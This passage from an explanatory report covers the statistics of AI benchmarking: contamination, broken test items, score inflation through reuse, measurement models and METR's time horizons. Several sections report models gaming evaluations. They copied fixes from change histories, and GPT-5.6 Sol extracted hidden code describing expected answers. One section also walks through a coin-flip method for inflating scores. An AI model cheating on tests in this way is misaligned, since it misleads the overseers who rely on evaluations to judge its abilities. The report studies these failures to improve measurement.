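Suppose the builder of a database benchmark collects 3,000 questions from real users and keeps the 1,000 that an older model failed. A new model's score of 87% on these is weak evidence of how it would do on the original 3,000. The interval would still be as narrow as if the 1,000 had been drawn at random, because the formula uses only the scores. NIST lists this problem among the open questions in AI measurement and notes that some evaluation results are "unjustifiably generalized".

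Moritz Hardt, a computer scientist, observes in *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks* (Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems) that accuracies generally fail to replicate from one dataset to another, even when the datasets are similar. So a confidence interval around a benchmark score will often miss the score on a second set of questions collected in a similar way.

### Leaked answers

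SWE-bench Verified, a widely used test of coding ability, takes its tasks from the public history of software projects, which AI developers also use as training data. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) calls the test "increasingly contaminated" and recommends a successor, SWE-bench Pro. OpenAI found that frontier models could reproduce the original programmers' fixes for some tasks, which is strong evidence that those fixes were in the training data. A model that can't reproduce a fix may still have learned from it, so failure to reproduce one is only weak evidence that the model never saw it.

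Models with tools can also look up answers during the test. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that Artificial Analysis, a firm that ranks models, dropped SWE-bench Pro after some models copied solutions from the projects' change histories. Hyrax (2026), a software vendor, describes an experiment by the coding company Cursor in which Claude Opus 4.8 Max scored 87.1% on the test but had retrieved the fix instead of working it out in 63% of its successes. When Cursor sealed the change histories and restricted internet access, the score fell to 73.0%.

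By those figures, the model had looked up answers to about 55% of all tasks, but its score fell only 14 points when it no longer could. If the restrictions didn't affect the other tasks, it still solved about three quarters of the tasks whose answers it had looked up before. Counting every lookup as a failure would therefore have understated its ability. But 73.0% may still be too high, because sealing the history doesn't remove anything the model memorised in training.

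### Test sets that developers reuse

A score can also drift upwards when no question leaks. Someone who sees nothing but scores can raise them without knowing anything about the subject. Take a test of 1,000 yes-or-no questions:

1. Submit 500 sets of answers chosen by coin flips. Each scores about 50%, some slightly more and some slightly less.
2. Reverse every answer in the sets that scored below 50%. The sets now agree with the key on about 51.3% of questions on average.
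3. For each question, choose the answer that most of the 500 sets give, and submit the result.

The final set scores about 71% on this test and would score 50% on a new one. Developers don't normally do this on purpose, but a team that tries hundreds of changes and keeps those that raise the score can inflate it in the same way. A larger test offers some protection, since the same procedure reaches only about 52% with 100,000 questions.

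Statistical theory therefore implies that researchers should restrict access to the test set. Machine-learning researchers have instead published theirs online, as Hardt recounts, and more than 15,000 papers report results on CIFAR-10, a small collection of images.

Tuning may also improve a feature that graders reward but users don't need. According to AI Engineer's (2026) summary of a conference talk, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy fears that teams are making models that do better on Arena, a popular leaderboard, through nested lists, bullet points and emojis, and not better models overall. A test on the task that users care about could reveal this problem, but a fresh random sample of Arena votes wouldn't, because the same voters would reward the same formatting.

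### Faulty questions

*FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)*, by the research organisation Epoch AI, describes a correction, released on 12 June 2026, to one of the hardest mathematics benchmarks. Expert mathematicians had written and vetted the problems, but 42% were faulty: Epoch AI corrected 135 of 350 and removed another 12. A month earlier, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* had reported that an AI-assisted review flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. After the correction, scores rose while rankings stayed broadly the same, according to Digital Applied's *FrontierMath v2* (2026). Scores tend to rise after such a correction because the main effect of a wrong answer key is that correct answers are marked wrong.

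In coding tests, faults can push the score either way. OpenAI audited the 731 public tasks of SWE-bench Pro in July 2026, less than five months after recommending the test, and withdrew its recommendation. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes four main faults:

- Tests that are too strict reject working code because it lacks some detail the prompt never mentioned.
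- Underspecified prompts leave out requirements that the hidden tests enforce.
- Tests with low coverage let incomplete fixes pass.
- Misleading prompts point the model towards the wrong behaviour.

An automated filter first flagged 286 suspicious tasks. AI agents that could run the code then examined the flagged tasks, and a researcher made the final judgement. This process found 200 broken tasks, or 27.4% of the benchmark. Separately, five experienced engineers reviewed each flagged task and found 249 broken, or 34.1%. OpenAI estimated the share at about 30%. Both reviews covered only flagged tasks, so the true share is higher if the filter missed any broken tasks.

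An independent audit, *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, judged 15–24% of the cases unsolvable. This figure may differ from OpenAI's partly because the audits counted different problems. In OpenAI's human review, the most common complaint for 9.4% of the benchmark was low test coverage, which makes a task too easy rather than unsolvable. Excluding those tasks lowers the human reviewers' count to about 25%.

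An audit makes it possible to bound the damage. Let $s$ be the score and $b$ the share of broken tasks. At one extreme the model passed all the broken tasks, and at the other it failed as many of them as its score allows. Its success rate on the sound tasks then lies in the range

$$\frac{s-b}{1-b}\ \le\ \text{rate on sound tasks}\ \le\ \min\!\left(1,\frac{s}{1-b}\right)$$

The best pass rate on SWE-bench Pro rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. If 30% of the tasks are broken ($b=0.30$), a score of 80.3% implies that the model passed between 72% and 100% of the sound tasks and at least a third of the broken ones, since sound tasks make up only 70% of the test. This calculation assumes that the audit identified every broken task, but nothing about how the model behaves. The same formula works for leaked questions if someone knows how many leaked.

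### Fresh, private and sequestered questions

Fresh questions are the most direct remedy for leaks and reuse. The company can take them from last week's log, which was recorded after the developer finished training the model. If the model scores 87% on an old benchmark and 80% on a fresh set, leaks or reuse could explain the drop, but the fresh questions may also just be harder. If an older model that predates the benchmark scores about the same on both sets, harder questions probably don't explain the 7-point drop. Programs like those of Chaudhary and colleagues can easily generate new questions, but the bound then covers only what the program generates.

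Benchmarks stay useful for longer when their questions are private. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), guidance from a group of government bodies called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, recommends keeping questions or answers private to reduce the risk of contamination. Scale AI, a data company, followed this approach with DualChem, a 600-question chemistry benchmark built with a NIST centre. The company's head of policy explains in FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* that models overfit to widely distributed tests.

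A developer may have access to a benchmark's private questions. Most FrontierMath problems are unpublished, but Epoch AI discloses that OpenAI funded the benchmark and has exclusive access to a subset of the problems. A tester who sends private questions to a model on its developer's servers also gives them to the developer, and must trust the developer not to keep them.

A sequestered test avoids that by running the model where the data is kept. NIST set up such a programme in July 2026. According to NIST's *AI Technology Evaluation (AITE) Overview & Road Map* (2026), outside experts supply unpublished datasets and developers submit models, which NIST runs in its own closed environment. NIST will publish each score with a measure of uncertainty. The programme started with three tests (on quantum dots, genomics and events in videos) and results from one model.

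Sequestering the questions doesn't address how they were chosen. NIST's *AI Technology Evaluation (AITE) FAQs* warns that performance on its tasks "should not be expected to be similar to new data and tasks". Sequestering also can't fully prevent tuning, because the coin-flip procedure needs only the scores. To prevent that, NIST would have to either limit how often a developer can submit or report scores less precisely.

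### Why rankings can be sounder than scores

Despite these faults, benchmarks have guided AI research surprisingly well. Hardt calls them "the mistake that made machine learning" and argues that their main scientific product is the ranking of models, not the scores. Rankings on CIFAR-10 largely agree with those on ImageNet, a much larger image benchmark, and ImageNet's rankings transfer to many other datasets. Researchers also built ImageNot from noisy web data, designing it to resemble ImageNet only in size. When they trained the main ImageNet-era model designs on it from scratch, the designs ranked in the same order as on ImageNet.

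A likely reason is that many faults affect all models alike. If a new set of questions is 10 points harder for every model, every score is wrong by 10 points and the models' ranking doesn't change. The same holds for a faulty answer key that marks correct answers wrong for every model, which fits what happened when Epoch AI corrected FrontierMath.

Hardt thinks this stability is weaker for language models. The ImageNet-era models all trained on the same data, but only a language model's developer knows what it trained on, and one model may have trained on far more material like the test than another. He suggests fine-tuning every model on the same task data before comparing them. That makes the comparison fairer, but it requires permission to train the models, and the scores apply to fine-tuned versions that nobody uses.

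Hardt's other concern is benchmarks that combine many tasks into one ranking. Suppose model A beats model B on two tasks and loses to it on a third. A's average place is 1.33 and B's is 1.67, so A leads. Now add two weak models that finish below both on the first two tasks but between B and A on the third. A's places are now 1, 1 and 4, an average of 2. B's are still 2, 2 and 1, an average of 1.67, so B leads, although neither model's answers have changed. Hardt reports that adding weak models to popular multi-task benchmarks can change the order of the top contenders in this way. Averaging raw scores would avoid this problem, but the tasks with the widest spread of scores would then dominate the ranking.

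Stanford AIMS Lab's *Compass and certificate* suggests that defenders and critics of benchmarks often have different uses in mind. A researcher choosing between two designs needs a compass, so the benchmark only has to rank them correctly. Someone issuing a bound needs a certificate, which requires the score itself to be accurate.

A ranking can support a bound when a lower-ranked model already has one. If the company has shown that its old model passes at least 80% of staff questions, and a benchmark ranks a new model above it, the new model should pass at least 80% too. This works only if the benchmark's ranking also holds for staff questions, which the company would be assuming.

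### What a report has to state

NIST published AI 800-2, a draft of reporting practices, in January 2026. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), written by researchers who study the reliability of AI agents, describes several of these practices. Evaluators should document their settings, consider publishing results for each question as well as the total, and qualify their claims. The draft also encourages them to release transcripts of what the model did, and cautions that a statistical analysis may leave out the effects of prompt format.

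The Princeton researchers support the draft but object that it concentrates on accuracy. They tested 14 frontier models in over 500 benchmark runs, repeating each task five times. Among models released between early 2024 and late 2025, accuracy rose steadily while overall reliability improved only slightly. Their definition of reliability includes whether an agent produces the same result twice, handles a reworded request and predicts when it is likely to fail. They say that an agent with 90% accuracy may be good enough to assist a person but not to work alone. Their findings are preliminary and come from a small set of benchmarks.

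Existing mathematics is enough to address this criticism. The company can bound the share of questions that the model passes five times out of five, which separates the steady model from the erratic one. It can also count severe failures, such as deleting a table, separately and give them their own upper bound. Faulty questions distort these measurements more than they distort accuracy. The Princeton group found, for example, that a wrong answer key makes a confident, correct model look overconfident.

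The international network's guidance builds on the NIST draft but leaves the interpretation of results out of its scope. Before anyone reads a score as a bound, the report should state:

1. the exact version of the model, its prompt, tools and settings, and the number of runs per question;
2. whether the number refers to benchmark accuracy, generalised accuracy or something stricter, such as five passes out of five;
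3. the population of questions, and how the tester drew the sample from it;
4. who had access to the questions and answers before the test, and whether the model could look them up during it;
5. how many models, prompts or versions the developer had already tried on the same questions;
6. how many questions and grades someone checked by hand, and how many were wrong;
7. the confidence level, the formula and any statistical model behind it.

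## Predicting performance on harder or different tasks

Suppose staff at the company start asking questions that need five tables, but no question in the test needed more than four. Reweighting can't help, because the sample has no five-table answers to weight. The company can still make a prediction if it assumes a rule that links its test results to performance on the new questions. A *measurement model* is one such rule. It places the difficulty of tasks and the ability of AI models on a common scale, and converts the difference between them into a probability of success. The prediction comes with an interval, but the interval is valid only if the assumed rule is correct.

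### Item response theory

*Item response theory* comes from educational testing, where it estimates the ability of students and the difficulty of questions from the same set of answers. Liu, Gala and colleagues (2026), in *BRIDGE*, apply its two-parameter form to AI models:

$$P(\text{pass})=\frac{1}{1+e^{-a_i(\theta_j-b_i)}}$$

Here $\theta_j$ is the ability of AI model $j$ and $b_i$ is the difficulty of task $i$. The discrimination $a_i$ sets how sharply the task separates able models from weak ones. A model whose ability equals the task's difficulty passes half the time. NIST's mixed model has a similar form but treats difficulty as a random draw, which is enough to estimate average performance on similar questions. To predict results on harder questions, the tester has to know how much harder they are.

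If the company assumes that a question needing $k$ tables has difficulty $k$ and that every question has a discrimination of 0.8, fitting the formula to the test results gives the query-writing model an ability of 6.06.

| Tables needed | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pass rate from the formula | 98% | 96% | 92% | 84% | 70% |

For five tables, the exponent is $-0.8\times1.06$, or about −0.85, so the prediction is 70%. If the ability estimate could be off by 0.36 in either direction, the prediction ranges from 64% to 76%. This is the "70%, give or take 6 points" listed in the first section as a model-based estimate.

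If the fifth table causes more trouble than the others did, so that the true difficulty is 6, the pass rate is 51%, far outside the interval. The company couldn't detect this from the answers to easier questions. Testing another 10,000 questions with up to four tables would narrow the interval around 70%.

The company guessed its difficulties from the number of tables. Liu and colleagues instead estimated them from the answers of many AI models to METR's software tasks and four other benchmarks. This works only for tasks that some model has solved. If every model fails a task, raising its estimated difficulty always improves the fit, so the data can't be used to determine how difficult it is. Liu and colleagues left such tasks out of their analysis of Cybench, a cybersecurity benchmark. Excluding them removes the most informative tasks for a tester who wants to know about harder ones.

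The scale also has no units, since adding 10 to every ability and every difficulty changes no prediction. Liu and colleagues gave it units by comparing difficulty with the time people need for the same tasks. Each unit of difficulty multiplied human time by about 2.26, so a task three units harder than a ten-minute one should take a person nearly two hours. This relationship accounts for 81% of the variation in the logarithm of human time, and the remaining variation is large enough that the estimate for a single task can be badly wrong.

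### Rating the demands of a task

If no AI model has tried a task, a tester has to judge its difficulty from the task itself. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025) provides 18 rubrics for this purpose. Each describes one kind of demand at levels from 0 to 5 and above, with three example tasks per level, and a language model uses them to rate new tasks. Eleven rubrics cover cognitive abilities such as logical reasoning, five cover fields of knowledge, and two cover how unusual a task is and how much material it contains, which can also make it harder. For example, ten simple additions marked as a single question are harder than one addition, although the arithmetic is no more demanding. A separate rating records how hard the answer is to guess.

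The team rated 16,108 questions from 63 tasks and gave them to 15 language models. To build an AI model's ability profile, they plot its success rate against the level of demand on each scale. They summarise each curve as one ability, which by the usual convention is the level of demand at which the success rate falls to 50%. Unlike abilities in ordinary item response theory, these don't depend on which other AI models took the test.

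A model's ability profile gives a rough prediction directly. In the paper's example, a model has abilities of 1, 2, 4 and 2 on four scales, and a task demands 0, 4, 1 and 0 on the same scales. The model will probably fail because the task demands 4 on the second scale, where the model's ability is 2. The profile therefore also shows which ability is too low.

Zhou and colleagues get better predictions from an *assessor*, a small statistical model trained on one AI model's results. It takes a question's demand levels and returns the probability that the AI model will answer correctly. These assessors predicted results on individual questions better than assessors built on text embeddings (numerical summaries of a text's content) or fine-tuned language models. Their advantage was largest on new tasks and benchmarks. A plausible reason is that the other assessors learn which topics the AI model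 tends to fail on, and a new benchmark covers different topics.

An assessor can beat other predictors and still be too inaccurate to support a bound. Its accuracy can also be misleading. If an AI model passes 87% of questions, someone who always predicts a pass will be right 87% of the time. A more useful check is calibration, which means, for example, that the model passes about 70% of the questions it was given a 70% chance of passing. The tester has to check this on the new kind of task, because good calibration on the old tasks may not carry over.

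The method will do worse where a task is hard for a reason that no rubric covers. The question "How many orders went out in March?" looks easy on all 18 scales, but the query-writing model often fails on it because the database has two date columns. Errors by the rating model can also make the method's predictions less accurate. *Scales++* (2025) uses GPT-4o's ratings on 16 of the scales to choose a small set of questions that can stand in for a large benchmark. This use is safer because the tester can compare the small set's results with those of the whole benchmark.

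### Hierarchical Bayesian models

Testers often have a little data on each of many related items. In 2025 the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI models, released HiBayES, a method for analysing such data with hierarchical Bayesian models. The models are called hierarchical because the data are nested, with runs grouped by question and questions grouped by subject or department. *LearnLM* (2024), a study of Google's AI tutors, used hierarchical regressions because each participant had tried each system several times.

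The statistical model assumes that the groups resemble one another to some degree, so each group's estimate borrows from the rest. Suppose the company asks ten questions from the legal department and the model passes six. Other departments average 87%, and their results are similar enough to count as much as 20 extra questions. The estimate for legal is then

$$\frac{6+0.87\times20}{10+20}=78\%$$

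with a 95% interval from 62% to 91%. The Clopper-Pearson interval, which uses only the ten answers, runs from 26% to 88%. In a full analysis the data determine how much each group borrows, and departments with widely varying pass rates would borrow less.

The result is a *credible interval*. It contains the true value with 95% probability if the statistical model is right, including its *prior*, the assumption about which values were likely before the test. A confidence bound, by contrast, has an error rate of at most 5% whatever the true value is. Suppose legal questions are unlike all the others and the true pass rate is 50%. With the borrowing fixed as above, the interval would contain 50% only if the model passed two questions or fewer, which happens about one time in 18. The method does well on average across departments that really are alike but fails on one that differs from the rest,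 which may be the one the company most needs to know about.

*Don't Pass@k* (2025) recommends credible intervals for ordinary benchmark scores too, with testers adding samples until the interval is narrow enough. Stopping this way doesn't change what a credible interval means. But unlike the anytime-valid methods, the interval doesn't limit the error rate for every possible true value.

### METR's time horizon

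The best-known model-based estimate of AI capability comes from METR, a research non-profit in Berkeley. Its *50% time horizon* is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person takes, at which it predicts that an AI model succeeds half the time. As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, this isn't the time an AI model can work alone, and AI models are usually several times faster than people on tasks they complete. METR computes it as follows:

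1. People with relevant skills try each task against the clock. METR takes the geometric mean of their successful times, or an expert's estimate if it has no reliable times.
2. The AI model tries each task several times, and a program grades each attempt as a pass or a fail.
3. METR fits a curve that links success to the length of the task, and reads off where it crosses 50%.

METR (2026), in a note on its modelling assumptions, gives the curve for a task of length $t$:

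$$P(\text{pass})=\frac{1}{1+e^{-\beta(\log h-\log t)}}$$

This is the item-response formula with the logarithm of human time as the difficulty. The horizon is $h$, and $\beta$ sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 has a horizon of 12 hours and succeeds 80% of the time on tasks that take people about 70 minutes, which makes $\beta$ about 0.6. The same curve predicts 66% success on four-hour tasks and 40% on 24-hour tasks.

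A 50% success rate can mean different things. GPT-5's horizon is 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks of roughly that length, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. It therefore falls between the steady and erratic models described in the first section.

METR computes its intervals with a bootstrap, which resamples the existing test to imitate drawing a new one. The suite has about 230 tasks in about 80 families of similar tasks. METR draws families at random, with repeats allowed, then tasks within each family and attempts within each task, and refits the curve to the resulting sample. It repeats this process many times, and the middle 95% of the horizons form the interval. For Claude Opus 4.6, the interval runs from 5 to 66 hours. The journalist Timothy B. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*,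 explains that the upper end is hard to estimate because the AI model solved some of the hardest tasks. METR (2026) had already enlarged the suite in January, raising the number of tasks of eight hours or more from 14 to 31, but none is longer than 30 hours.

The width of this interval reflects how much the estimate depends on a few tasks. When METR left out the publicly available tasks, the horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 fell from 12 hours to 7 hours and 11 minutes, mainly because of a handful of optimisation problems on which the model does unusually well.

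### What the interval leaves out

Until March 2026, METR's software mistakenly subtracted a penalty for steepness, which made every fitted curve a little too shallow. For strong AI models, a shallower curve crosses 50% later, so correcting the mistake cut recent horizons by up to 20%. The bootstrap could not have revealed the problem, because every resampled fit carried the same penalty.

The shape of the curve affects the estimate even without a mistake. When METR counted every attempt by Claude Opus 4.6 at a task shorter than 15 minutes as a success, the AI model's estimated horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though the change could only improve its record. A logistic curve predicts almost no failures on very easy tasks, so a few careless failures there make the fitted curve flatter, and a flatter curve gives a longer horizon. With other reasonable curves, the estimate for this AI model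 varied by a factor of about 1.5.

*How to game the METR plot* points out a similar oddity in an older result. Claude 3.7 Sonnet succeeded on about 60% of tasks that take one to two hours, but METR put its horizon at 59 minutes. The model had solved no tasks that take two to four hours, and those failures lowered the whole curve.

The human times are uncertain too. METR estimates that 80% of individual human attempts fall within a factor of three of a task's true length. The longest recorded times are probably overestimates, because extreme values in noisy data tend to be exaggerated. Correcting for this might lower the horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 by 25 to 40%, though METR says it is very unsure of the size of the correction.

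In June 2026 the largest disagreement came from grading. METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and found that it cheated more often than any public AI model it had tested with the same basic agent software. In one task, the AI model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. The horizon depends on what METR does with those runs:

| Treatment of cheating runs | 50% horizon | 95% interval |
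|---|---|---|
| Count as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | over 270 hours | none reported |

METR normally counts cheating as failure, and the interval calculated that way excludes both of the other estimates. METR's bootstrap shows how the result might change with different tasks of the same kind, but it keeps the grading rule fixed. Discarding the cheating runs left no data on several informative long tasks. The upper end of 11,400 hours is more than five years of full-time work, and it comes from extending the curve to hundreds of times the length of the longest task.

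None of these treatments is fully correct. Counting a run with cheating as a failure may understate the AI model's ability, because the model might have solved the task honestly if cheating had been impossible. This treatment is therefore wrong for anyone who needs an upper bound. Counting the run as a success credits the model with solving a problem that it avoided. METR considers none of the three numbers a robust measurement. It relied on the long-term trend and benchmark scores from OpenAI to judge that GPT-5.6 Sol was not far ahead of other AI models.

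### Held-out tasks and alternative curves

A tester can check a measurement model by hiding some results, fitting the model to the rest and comparing its predictions with the hidden results. METR hid one family of tasks at a time, because two tasks from the same family can be so alike that the result on one reveals the result on the other. Curves with one steepness shared by all AI models predicted best, ahead of METR's own method, which fits a separate steepness for each AI model.

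Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, ran similar tests and found a further improvement when they kept the shared steepness but replaced $\log t$ with a flexible curve, fitted to the data, for how difficulty grows with human time. Difficulty barely rises between 2 and 30 minutes and then climbs steadily. An AI model can therefore move from 3 minutes to 30 with much less progress than it needs to go from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Their results don't contradict the exponential growth of horizons over time, but equal steps on METR's chart need not represent the same gain in ability.

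Hiding families at random mostly tests predictions within the range of the data. A test of extrapolation should hide the hardest tasks. The company could fit its formula to questions with one to three tables, then compare the formula's prediction of 84% for four tables with the actual results. If the model passed only 60 of 100 four-table questions, the company should not trust the formula for five tables. A result near 84 would be encouraging, but the formula could still fail at five tables.

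The company should also try another rule that fits the same results. In the table above, the failure rate roughly doubles with each extra table, from 2% to 4%, 8% and 16%. If the company assumes exact doubling, it gets almost the same pass rates up to four tables but different ones further out:

| Tables needed | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Item-response formula | 84% | 70% | 51% |
| Failure rate doubles | 84% | 68% | 36% |

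The doubling rule predicts a failure rate of 128% at seven tables, so it must stop holding by then. The company can't tell from the existing results which rule predicts better at six tables. It could report the range between the two predictions, though a third rule might give a prediction outside that range.

The same difficulty arises at the other end of the curve, where reliability is high. By METR's formula, Claude Opus 4.6 succeeds 99% of the time only on tasks of about 20 seconds. That number depends almost entirely on the assumed shape of the curve. METR doesn't report 99% horizons, partly because measuring them would require many more very short tasks, and a few broken tasks could ruin the result.

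### Past forecasts and real work

Forecasting the performance of future AI models also requires extrapolating through time. In March 2025, METR first estimated that time horizons double every seven months. At that pace they would have grown about 2.4-fold over the next nine months, but METR (2026) reports that they grew about sixfold. METR (2026) also includes a warning from one of the measure's main authors that many people overstate its precision.

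Predictions have also overestimated progress. In August 2025, ryan_greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, reviewed his earlier arguments for very fast progress that year. An eight-hour horizon by then would have been consistent with them, but GPT-5's was a little over two hours. *METR Time Horizons* put growth at about tenfold a year in early 2026 but expected it to slow in 2026 or 2027. The trend may also depend on spending. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, note that horizons and computing power have grown together since 2019, and computing power may not keep growing as fast.

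Nobody can check a forecast once AI models outgrow the test. By May 2026, METR was labelling time-horizon measurements above 16 hours unreliable. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that METR released an update in November. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update adds much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. In one of the new tasks, AI models had to design new tests of AI, and METR's staff judged none of the designs useful.

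That result concerns a different kind of task, and a horizon measured on one kind may poorly predict the horizon on another. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) found horizons of 50 to 200 minutes in software, mathematics contests and science questions, but METR expects them to vary by several orders of magnitude across all paid work. Much real work, unlike the paper's tasks, is neither self-contained nor gradable by a program.

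OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often the company's agents succeed at its own research tasks. On tasks that would take a person two to four hours, the success rate rose from 23% in March to 46% in October. The rate also varied with the kind of work, from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing code that serves models to users. By comparison, a 12-hour horizon like that of Claude Opus 4.6 implies a success rate of about 70% on three-hour tasks. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the writer Ramez Naam extrapolates METR's horizons at an 80% success rate to newer AI models. He finds that the extrapolated horizons are 33 times as long as those supported by OpenAI's internal data and 41 times as long as those supported by Google's.

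Some of this gap arises because METR times people who are new to a project, while OpenAI's estimates presumably refer to its own researchers, who already know their projects. Naam mentions that newcomers can be expected to take up to ten times as long. If a three-hour task for an insider takes a newcomer 30 hours, the 12-hour curve predicts 37% rather than 70%, which is much closer to OpenAI's 23% in March. The AI models also differ, so this calculation can't show how much of the gap remains. It does show that users who read METR's hours as their own staff's hours will expect far too much of the AI.

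The query-writing company could settle its question more cheaply by testing a random sample of 100 five-table questions, which would give a margin of about 10 points without any assumption about difficulty. For projects that take a person several weeks, 100 graded attempts could cost more than the answer is worth, and a tester may be able to afford only a model-based estimate.

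## Estimating successes and failures too rare to sample

Even 100 attempts may reveal little about a rare outcome. Suppose the company asks the query-writing model to produce a complete quarterly report on its own, and all 100 runs fail. The rule for tests with no failures also works for tests with no successes, so the company can conclude with 95% confidence that the chance of success is below 3% per run. If the true chance is 1 in 1,000, a test of 100 runs will produce no successes about 90% of the time. Over 1,000 attempts, though, the same model has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once, because $1-0.999^{1000}=0.63$. If the true chance is just under 3%, at least one success in 1,000 attempts is practically certain.

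A short test therefore provides little evidence about what a model will do over many attempts. To claim with 95% confidence that the chance of any success in 1,000 future attempts is at most 5%, the tester needs to see about 58,000 failures in a row.

Safety engineers met this limit in conventional software. In 1993 Butler and Finelli, and separately Littlewood and Strigini, argued that testing can't establish the failure rates required of life-critical systems. If flight-control software may fail only once in a billion hours, by the same rule it must be tested for three billion hours without a failure, which would take one machine about 340,000 years.

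### Success over repeated attempts

Testers call the chance that at least one of $k$ attempts at a task succeeds *pass@k*. If every attempt succeeds independently with probability $p$, pass@k equals $1-(1-p)^k$. A tester who has made $m$ attempts and seen $c$ successes can estimate it by

$$1-\binom{m-c}{k}\Big/\binom{m}{k}$$

which is the chance that $k$ runs picked at random from the $m$ include a success. With 3 successes in 10 runs, the estimate of pass@5 is 92%. The formula works only for $k$ up to $m$, and without any successes it always gives zero. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) describes pass@k as an optimistic bound on a model's capabilities and the chance of passing all $k$ times as a pessimistic one. Neither is a confidence bound, since the tester still has to estimate both from a limited number of runs.

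Two models with the same average success rate can differ greatly in pass@k. A model with a 1 in 1,000 chance of solving each task will solve about 63% of the tasks within 1,000 attempts. Another model with a 10% chance on one task in a hundred and no chance on the rest has the same average, but will solve only 1% of the tasks. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026) therefore gives each task its own success probability and estimates it from repeated attempts.

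A few failed attempts don't show that an agent can't solve a task. In *Contain, Conform, Compare (Extended Version)* (2026), a small coding agent failed all eight runs on 83 of 128 tasks. Two modified versions made another 664 runs on those 83 tasks and solved seven of the tasks at least once. The modifications may not have helped, because an agent that solves a task one time in ten has a 43% chance of failing all eight runs.

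### Splitting a task into milestones

If nobody can afford enough complete runs, a tester can estimate the chance of each step instead. Højmark, Pimpale and colleagues (2024), in *Analyzing Probabilistic Methods for Evaluating Agent Capabilities*, examined a method of this kind that Phuong and colleagues had proposed:

1. List the milestones on the way to the final result, in order.
2. Run the agent many times from the start and record how often it reaches the first milestone.
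3. For each later milestone, start the agent as if it had completed the earlier ones, using either a human-written solution or one of the agent's own successful runs.
4. Multiply the success rates.

Suppose the quarterly report has four milestones and the model has a 10% chance of completing each. Its chance of finishing the report is then 1 in 10,000. With 400 complete runs, the tester would see no successes 96% of the time. With 100 runs at each milestone instead, the tester would see about ten successes at each and could estimate the chance of finishing the report with a typical relative error of about 60%.

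Højmark and colleagues tried the method on ten tasks with GPT-4o and GPT-3.5 Turbo, using 100 complete runs per task and 100 runs per milestone. When they counted a complete run as a success only if the agent passed every milestone in order, the measured rate fell outside the method's 97.5% interval on one task. When they looked only at the final answer, which is what usually matters, it fell outside on seven. The milestone estimate was too low on all ten tasks, though by very different amounts:

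| Task | Milestone estimate | Upper end of its interval | Measured success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change a program twice | 0.1% | 0.3% | 3% |
| Solve puzzles hidden in folders | 39% | 48% | 79% |
| Calculate quantities of a gas | 56% | 65% | 91% |
| Submit 1, then keep doubling it | 95% | 97% | 96% |

The estimate leaves out every route that skips milestones or reaches them in another order. For example, the query-writing model might produce the report with one long query, without creating the intermediate tables that the tester listed. The first row matters most for rare successes, and the estimate there is too low by a factor of about 30. Three successes in 100 runs is little evidence, but even the lower end of the Clopper-Pearson interval, 0.6%, is twice the method's upper limit. The estimate has no guarantee, and it is usually too low, which is dangerous for anyone who needs an upper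 bound.

Phuong and colleagues used a second method for tasks on which the agent fails even with milestones. At each step, a human expert looks through several possible continuations, starting with the model's most probable one, and picks the first that seems to make progress. If the expert picks number $i$, the estimated chance of success is multiplied by $1/(i(i+1))$. Even picking the first continuation halves the estimate, so ten trivial steps reduce it about a thousandfold. On the doubling task, where the agent succeeded 96% of the time, the method gave an estimate of 0.4%.

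### Bounds from milestones that the agent never passes

Milestone tests can produce a confidence bound under stronger assumptions. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) studies the case in which every test at every milestone fails, and shows that the bound depends heavily on how much progress the agent loses when it fails.

Take four milestones with ten failed tests at each. If the chance of success is the same at every milestone, 40 failures in a row limit it to 8.8% at 97.5% confidence. The chance of passing all four milestones in a row is then at most $0.088^4$, or about 1 in 17,000. (Unequal chances that fit the record equally well give a smaller product.)

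If each failure sends the agent back to the beginning, it must pass all four milestones in a row to complete the task. In 169 attempts, each at a single milestone, there are 166 places where such a run could begin, so the chance of completing the task is at most 166 in 17,000, or about 1%. If the agent instead keeps its progress after a failure, it needs only four successes in total, and with the same test results its chance is guaranteed to stay at or below 1% for no more than 10 attempts.

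The bound assumes that the agent can't bypass the milestones, an assumption that failed in the experiments of Højmark and colleagues. It also assumes that the agent never does better at a milestone in real use than from the prepared starting point, whatever has happened before. Suppose the model completes both of two milestones in the 5% of sessions where it finds the right documentation, and neither in the rest. Testing each milestone in fresh sessions gives a 5% success rate for each, and multiplying these gives 0.25%, but the model completes both in 5% of sessions. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues note that the milestone tests don't check this assumption.

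### Importance sampling with a modified model

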